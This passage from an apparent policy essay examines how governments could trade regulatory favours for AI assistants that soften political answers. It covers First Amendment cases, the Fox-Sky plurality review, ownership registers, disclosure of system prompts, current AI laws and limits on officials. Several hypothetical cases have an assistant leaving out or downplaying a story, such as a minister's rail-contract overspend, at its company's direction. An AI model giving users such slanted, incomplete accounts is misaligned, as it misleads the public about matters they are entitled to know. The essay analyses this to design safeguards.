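*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a conference paper on alignment (making AI systems follow human intentions and values), extends the objection to the technical methods. People can use training-text filtering, post-training, system prompts and output filters to enforce whatever values they choose. A developer can use them to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb, and a government can use them to stop it from criticising the government, so improving these methods also makes better censorship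 possible.

Their main example is China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts the model must refuse. About half of these refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Technically, this resembles the bias tests American agencies may request. The two differ in who writes the questions and in whether the government's critics could also accept the "right" answer.

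Ball and Hackemann also explain that a developer may apply the strictest government's demands to all its users, because tuning a separate model for every market is expensive. The American order covers only federal purchases, but a company that trains one model for agencies and the public might change it for both. This remains a prediction, and the Brookings quizzes showed little sign of it.

Supporters of neutrality rules can answer that the danger comes from the enforcer, and that a better-designed one would reduce it. If an independent body published its questions and scoring in advance, a minister couldn't add a complaint about the rail contract the week before a merger decision. If it gave reasons and companies could appeal, a court could overturn a politically motivated ruling, as the High Court has overturned some of Ofcom's rulings. Outsiders could also run the tests themselves to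 check whether the body treated all companies alike.

This reply is sound but incomplete. Published tests constrain the enforcing body, but it would also need some secret questions, as any auditor does. Formal independence may not be enough either. The FCC is a commission with members from both parties, and its chair still warned broadcasters about Jimmy Kimmel. Ball and Hackemann propose independent auditors, and benchmarks that test for deference to authority as well as left or right bias. They concede that no one in the debate has found an answer for cases where the state itself abuses its power.

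A neutrality rule is safest where independent courts and regulators already keep the risk of a favour exchange fairly low. In Orbán's Hungary, the officials who rewarded friendly outlets would also have influenced the body that judged those outlets' neutrality.

### What the First Amendment allows

The United States could not simply impose due impartiality on AI companies. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a Texas law that stopped large social networks from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and a Florida law that, among other things, protected candidates' accounts. A majority said that a platform makes its own expressive choices when it selects and arranges other people's posts, much as a newspaper does. The government may not interfere with those choices just to create what it considers a better balance of opinions.

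The Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law was valid, because the lower courts had not examined all the ways the laws might apply. Three justices regarded the majority's discussion of free speech as non-binding. Even so, a law that required ChatGPT to balance its political answers would face a serious challenge under the majority's reasoning. The argument used to uphold the Fairness Doctrine would be hard to reuse, since AI assistants don't need scarce radio frequencies.

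Legal scholars cited *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about informal government pressure, against Missouri's letters. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook unrelated violations if the insurance market Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that an official may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf, and added that an offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat. That covers part of a favour exchange, since a minister who offers to drop an investigation in return for softer answers is making much the same offer.

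The protection is weaker in practice. The Court decided only that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a violation. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the damages claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Neither case was about machine-written text. One view is that an assistant's answers are its company's speech, because the company trains and instructs the model. Another is that an answer is more like a product's output, because nobody at the company chose the words. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that a platform's claim to protection might be weaker if it let an AI system decide for itself which posts to remove. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. An official who wants to regulate political answers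 could build on the second view, but users also have a constitutional interest in receiving information.

A government agency has much more freedom to choose the AI tools it buys for its own use than to control what a company tells the public. But it may not use contracts to punish a company for its opinions. The two courts that considered Anthropic's exclusion from military supply disagreed about whether the Pentagon had done this.

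Ball and Hackemann note that the First Amendment would probably stop the American government from ordering censorship, but might also give some protection to a company that manipulates its own model. If Elon Musk chose to make Grok favour a president, a law against that favouritism would probably fail. To prosecute him, the government would have to show that he had received something in return.

The First Amendment is most useful to a company that wants to resist government pressure. A company that has agreed to soften its answers has no reason to sue, and its users would struggle to sue instead. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users and two states objected to federal pressure on platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court ruled that they lacked standing because they hadn't shown that the government's pressure had caused them harm. Users who never learned that an AI had left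 something out would have even less evidence of harm.

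## Ownership rules, disclosure and limits on official discretion

A neutrality rule needs someone to judge an assistant's answers, and a government can use that judge for its own ends. Other safeguards make the trade itself harder to arrange, without anyone having to judge the answers. In the invented example with six AI companies, buying their silence cost the government 330, while silence from every news source would be worth 1,000 to it. Each row below changes one of the numbers that determine the price of 330.

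| What changes | Price of silence from all the AI companies |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 330 |
| Mergers reduce the six companies to three | 165 |
| Disclosure raises the chance of exposure from a quarter to a half | 630 |
| Rules for officials raise the cost of delivering one unit of benefit from 0.5 to 2 | 1,320 |

Ownership rules can prevent the mergers in the second row. Disclosure deters the company, and so does separating its lobbyists from its engineers, because more people would have to know about the deal. Rules for officials deter the minister. In this example, they would leave him worse off for granting the favour, even if he got complete silence in return.

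### The Fox-Sky review

Britain has applied an ownership rule to an owner with a political record. In December 2016 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox bid for the 61% of the broadcaster Sky that it did not own. The Murdoch family trust held about 38% of the votes in both Fox and News Corp, which publishes The Sun and The Times.

The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds in April 2017. Andrea Prat, who devised the attention-share measure, explains why in *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Competition regulators consider whether customers will pay more, and a television company and a newspaper hardly compete for the same customers. British law allows a separate review of plurality, the presence of many independently controlled news sources, and the culture minister ordered one from the Competition and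 Markets Authority (CMA).

The CMA's *21st Century Fox, Inc and Sky Plc* (2018) lists ways a powerful media owner might sway politics, including "receiving favourable policy outcomes in return for support from its media outlets".

The CMA used a measure close to attention share. Sky had about 6% of Britain's news consumption and News Corp about 3%, though their combined share was roughly 10% because the separate figures were rounded. Adjustments, such as for the time people spent on each source, raised the total to as much as 13%. By Prat's formula, an owner with 10% could overturn a lead of at most 11 points, and only if every voter was credulous. Fox argued that 10% was too little to matter.

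The CMA disagreed. The combined outlets reached 31% of the public, and about a third of their customers used three news sources or fewer. The Murdochs would have been the only owners with news on television, in print, online and on radio. Over two and a half years, ministers had also met the family and News Corp's representatives significantly more often than they had met other newspaper owners.

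Fox offered to protect Sky News with a "firewall" of promises, or to put it into a separate company that Fox would still own. The CMA rejected both, because Sky News would have depended on Fox for money and nobody could have monitored the promises properly. It recommended selling Sky News to Disney, because a sale would need no monitoring. The minister accepted the recommendation in June 2018, according to the CMA's *21st Century Fox / Sky merger inquiry* page. That September the American cable company Comcast outbid Fox for Sky, so the remedy never took effect.

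The CMA thought the Murdochs could not have made Sky News back a party, because broadcasting rules forbid it. It feared that Sky News and the newspapers would "push certain stories, or downplay others", which those rules would not necessarily prevent. An AI assistant that shortens its account of a rail contract is also downplaying a story.

### Counting an assistant's share

The CMA's method works less well for a company that repackages other people's news. Facebook's share of British news consumption rose from 3% in 2013 to 7% in 2016, more than Sky's. The CMA left Facebook out of the main comparison because it produced no news of its own. As a check, the CMA reassigned the share of intermediaries such as Facebook to news publishers, which raised the Murdoch total from 10% to 11%.

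Suppose a voter relies equally on the BBC, The Times and an assistant that summarises both. If the assistant counts as a source, its owner has a third of that voter's attention. If the assistant's share is reassigned to the publishers, the BBC and The Times have half each and the assistant's owner has none. The first method is better for assessing the risk of a favour exchange, because the assistant's owner decides whether a story about overspending on a rail contract appears in the summary. The second better shows who could uncover the overspending, so a regulator would need to publish both.

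Surveys probably also miss much of this use, as they do with news websites. In the data the CMA examined, 22% of people recalled getting news from the BBC's website, while web tracking put its monthly reach at 60%. For Sky News the figures were 5% and 21%, though some of the tracked visitors may have come for something other than news.

A bigger gap is that a British plurality review starts only when media companies merge. ChatGPT built its audience without a merger, so there was no deal to examine. American rules are narrower still. Prat pointed out in 2020 that the FCC's ownership rules would not stop Facebook from buying Fox News, though these were then the country's two largest news sources.

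### Dragomir's map

*Who Owns the Answer* (Dragomir, 2026) proposes that media regulators track control over assistants continuously instead of waiting for a merger. Its framework has five layers: training data, models, compute (chips and data centres), interfaces (the products people use) and alignment (the training and policies that shape what a model will say). Dragomir treats alignment as a form of editorial power, although the people who do it are not editors. Dragomir also sorts the information a regulator might want into three tiers by how easily outsiders can observe it.

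| Tier | What belongs to it | What it could reveal in the invented merger case |
|---|---|---|
| Observable now | interfaces, cited sources, publishers' licences, access for web crawlers, traffic to publishers | the assistant has stopped linking to the newspaper that broke the rail-contract story |
| Partly observable | ownership, partnerships, dependence on other firms' models and computing, public contracts | the company needs something from the economy minister |
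| Hardly observable | full training data, internal alignment decisions, confidential agreements | who asked for softer answers, and why |

Regulators could therefore see signs of both the slant and the motive, but the evidence connecting them is in the last tier. Dragomir advises starting with the first tier and building up disclosure duties for the others.

One proposal is for regulators to publish a register of the main assistants in their country, listing each one's owner and the model it runs on. This would help show how many companies a government would have to win over to keep the assistants silent. If ten assistants run on one company's model, a minister who can influence how that company trains it needs a deal with only that company, which a simple count of assistants would not reveal. Merger reviewers could also use the register to judge deals between AI companies and publishers.

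Dragomir describes how seven countries could collect the data, but nobody has done so yet, so the plan is untested. Dragomir also warns that a government could abuse such a system by naming "trusted sources" in a partisan way, and calls for an independent body, public methods and a right of appeal.

### AI companies that own media

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it had bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites a reported price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars for a show with about 70,000 viewers per episode. An audience that small would not raise concerns in a media plurality review.

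OpenAI promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts to go easier on the company. But the show reports to Chris Lehane, a political strategist who has led OpenAI's dealings with governments, and its staff will also help with the company's marketing. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reports that OpenAI will close the show's advertising business. TBPN will then depend on OpenAI for money, and outsiders can't enforce the promise of editorial independence. The CMA found the same weaknesses in Fox's plans for Sky News. Nothing suggests that TBPN has traded coverage with a government.

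Licensing deals avoid review more easily because they don't change ownership. News Corp and Axel Springer, among others, have licensed their journalism to OpenAI. Dragomir observes that an AI company can decide whether to cite, summarise or exclude a publisher without owning any of it. The think tank interface has warned that AI summaries may take the most traffic from smaller outlets that depend on advertising, so the number of independent newsrooms could fall without any mergers.

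Size limits don't remove the owner's motive, because they don't affect the owner's other businesses. Prat therefore suggests restricting media ownership by people with large interests elsewhere, or imposing safeguards against conflicts of interest. A strict restriction on assistants would separate Gemini from Google's search and cloud businesses, and Grok from SpaceX, which launches satellites for the Pentagon. It would also cut assistants off from the companies that can afford the computing power. A firm that made only an assistant would still want chips, data-centre permits and light regulation.

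### What companies could publish

A company that has to disclose its changes can still soften an answer, but it leaves evidence. Companies already publish some of what an investigator would need. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025, and Anthropic publishes dated versions of the prompts for its Claude apps. A favour would be easiest to hide in what they leave out. Anthropic's published text in 2025 omitted the instructions for web search, and Convovo could not read all the text in its requests to Grok. Only somebody with access to the company's systems can confirm that a published prompt is complete.

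A dated log of changes would be more useful if it also covered search settings, filters and refusal rules, so that an investigator could match a softened answer to a logged change. Companies can reasonably object that publishing search settings would help spammers and propagandists. They could instead publish the date and subject of each change and give the details only to an auditor. Dragomir proposes a similar arrangement for contracts, in which regulators would collect the terms in confidence and report only categories.

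Nobody can retest a model that its maker has withdrawn, such as Grok 3. If companies had to keep each released version for two years, along with its prompts and settings, an auditor could test the March version of an assistant with questions written in June. The auditor would also need a stored copy of the documents its search could find in March, because the web changes.

None of this records what the minister wanted. Companies could do so by publishing every approach from an official about political answers, with the date, the office, the complaint and the company's response. Google has published figures on governments' requests to remove content since 2010, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report the orders they receive from authorities. That requirement doesn't cover an informal telephone call, though, and a company that has struck a bargain has the strongest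 reason not to disclose one.

Officials and companies could both keep records of their meetings, so that a meeting missing from one record would show up in the other. British ministers have published lists of their meetings with media owners and editors since 2011. Such lists would still miss an unspoken understanding, but they could show, for example, that an economy minister met a company three times while its merger was pending.

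### What the law requires now

Legislators have passed several transparency laws for AI in the past few years, nearly all with other dangers in mind.

| Law | What it requires | Does it reach a politically softened answer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to media pluralism, public debate and elections, and undergo outside audits | Possibly |
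| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training content | Hardly |
| EU Media Freedom Act | States must assess media mergers for their effect on pluralism, and award state advertising by published criteria | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
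| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers, from 2028 | No |

The Digital Services Act comes closest. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the Act's strictest rules. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, against a threshold of 45 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). A year earlier, Kuenzler and Schmid had expected most such products to fall outside these rules.

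OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). It will have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service, which include harm to elections and to media freedom and pluralism. Trading political answers for regulatory favours could count as such a risk, but OpenAI writes the assessment itself. The Act also lets approved researchers request data, which might allow them to compare answers from month to month.

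The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that a political body with such power can itself threaten free expression. The Commission also rules on large mergers and enforces the AI Act, so it could do favours for the companies it polices. But a national minister who wants to influence an assistant's answers privately can't give the Commission orders.

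The AI Act classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk. A general assistant has no such declared purpose, so a company that softened a few answers would probably fall outside that category. A regulator would also learn little about a favour from the summaries of training content that the Act requires. Dragomir points out that a regulator can't judge the diversity of sources from a general summary.

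The American state laws address catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. New York's law, described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois law, described in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), take a similar approach. An auditor in Illinois could therefore find a company's safety procedures in order even if its assistant hid a minister's overspending.

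A state that extended these laws to political answers would face First Amendment objections. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that made social networks report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Courts might be more likely to uphold a duty to log the date of each change than a duty to explain political judgements, but none has decided this for AI assistants.

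### Boards, editors and engineers

Newspapers have used independent boards to keep owners from interfering in the news, but the boards have worked poorly against determined owners. When Murdoch bought The Times in 1981, he promised ministers that the editor could not be dismissed without the approval of independent directors. Harold Evans, the editor he appointed, resigned a year later after a long conflict with Murdoch, so the directors never voted on a dismissal. In 2022 ministers released Murdoch's company from the promises.

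The same thing happened at The Wall Street Journal. When Murdoch bought the paper's parent company in 2007, he agreed to a special committee with a say over the paper's top editors. The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, left the following April, and the committee heard about it only after he had agreed to go. A board's power to veto a dismissal doesn't stop an owner from making an editor want to leave.

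Fox offered a similar arrangement for Sky News, in which a committee of independent directors would approve any new head of news. The CMA noted that these directors knew little about British television news, and that Rupert and James Murdoch, who knew a great deal about it, would probably influence the choice. The owner would still set the budget. The Guardian has a sturdier arrangement because a trust owns it, so it has no proprietor with other companies to protect.

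An AI company could adopt the same idea by barring the staff who negotiate with governments from instructing the staff who write system prompts, choose sources and set refusal rules. A reviewer outside both groups would have to approve any change that concerns a named politician or public body. OpenAI did the opposite when it put TBPN under Lehane. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no shares can appoint a majority of the directors, but the trust exists to serve the company's broad public mission, not to oversee political answers in particular.

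Such a separation would stop a lobbyist from ordering the June answer directly. It would do little against a chief executive who controls everyone's pay, and nothing at a company like Musk's, where the owner openly gives the instructions.

The engineer who receives the order could also act as a check, but the law gives engineers little protection. SB 53 protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but leaving out a sentence about a rail contract is not such a risk. Californian law also protects staff who report a suspected crime to the authorities, but an engineer who doesn't know about the merger has no reason to suspect a crime. The authority that receives the report might also answer to the minister who benefited. Engineers would be safer with a legal right to report political interference to a court, a legislature or an independent regulator, whether or not it was a crime. Companies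 would also have to give up contracts that punish criticism, such as OpenAI's exit agreements, which until May 2024 threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned.

### Rules for the officials

Every safeguard inside the company depends on people the company pays. Limits on officials' discretion don't depend on those people, and they work even if the company wants a deal, because a minister who has no power over a merger can't offer to approve it in return for favourable political answers.

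Murdoch's two bids for Sky show how much procedure matters. In 2011 the minister, Jeremy Hunt, was preparing to accept a promise to spin off Sky News instead of sending the bid for a full review. His adviser's friendly messages to Murdoch's lobbyist were secret at the time. For the later bid, the CMA published 36 submissions, transcripts of 14 hearings and its reasons, and rejected a comparable plan. The minister still made the final decision, but would have had to overrule a detailed public report to favour Fox. The process is weakest at the start, because the minister also decides whether to order a plurality review at all.

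Officials could publish their conditions for chips, contracts and permits in advance and, by a fixed deadline, approve every applicant that meets them. A company that met the conditions would not need the minister's goodwill and would have grounds to challenge a refusal in court. But officials would lose some useful flexibility. An export licence may depend on secret intelligence about the buyer, and a fixed list of conditions helps adversaries find ways round it. Governments will therefore keep discretion where national security is involved, which covers many of the decisions that matter most to AI companies, including the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

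A less demanding measure is to require disclosure of contacts while a decision is pending. People who lobby the FCC about a merger must usually file a public summary of what they said. That rule was written for applicants and lobbyists, so it did not stop the FCC's own chair from warning broadcasters on a podcast. Legislators could go further and bar any official involved in a company's application from contacting the company about what its assistant says. A minister with a genuine complaint about a false answer could submit it in writing through another office.

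Europe has the strongest rules on state advertising. The Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires public bodies to award state advertising by open criteria and to publish what they spend each year. If Hungary had followed such a rule after 2010, state-owned firms would have had to explain why they moved their advertising budgets to Simicska's newspapers and billboards. The rule covers media companies and online platforms, but it may not apply to payments to OpenAI because ChatGPT is now legally a search engine.

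Any of these rules can fail if the government bound by them can also suspend them. Orbán's government did this in 2018, when it exempted a merger of friendly media outlets from competition review by declaring the merger a matter of national strategic importance.
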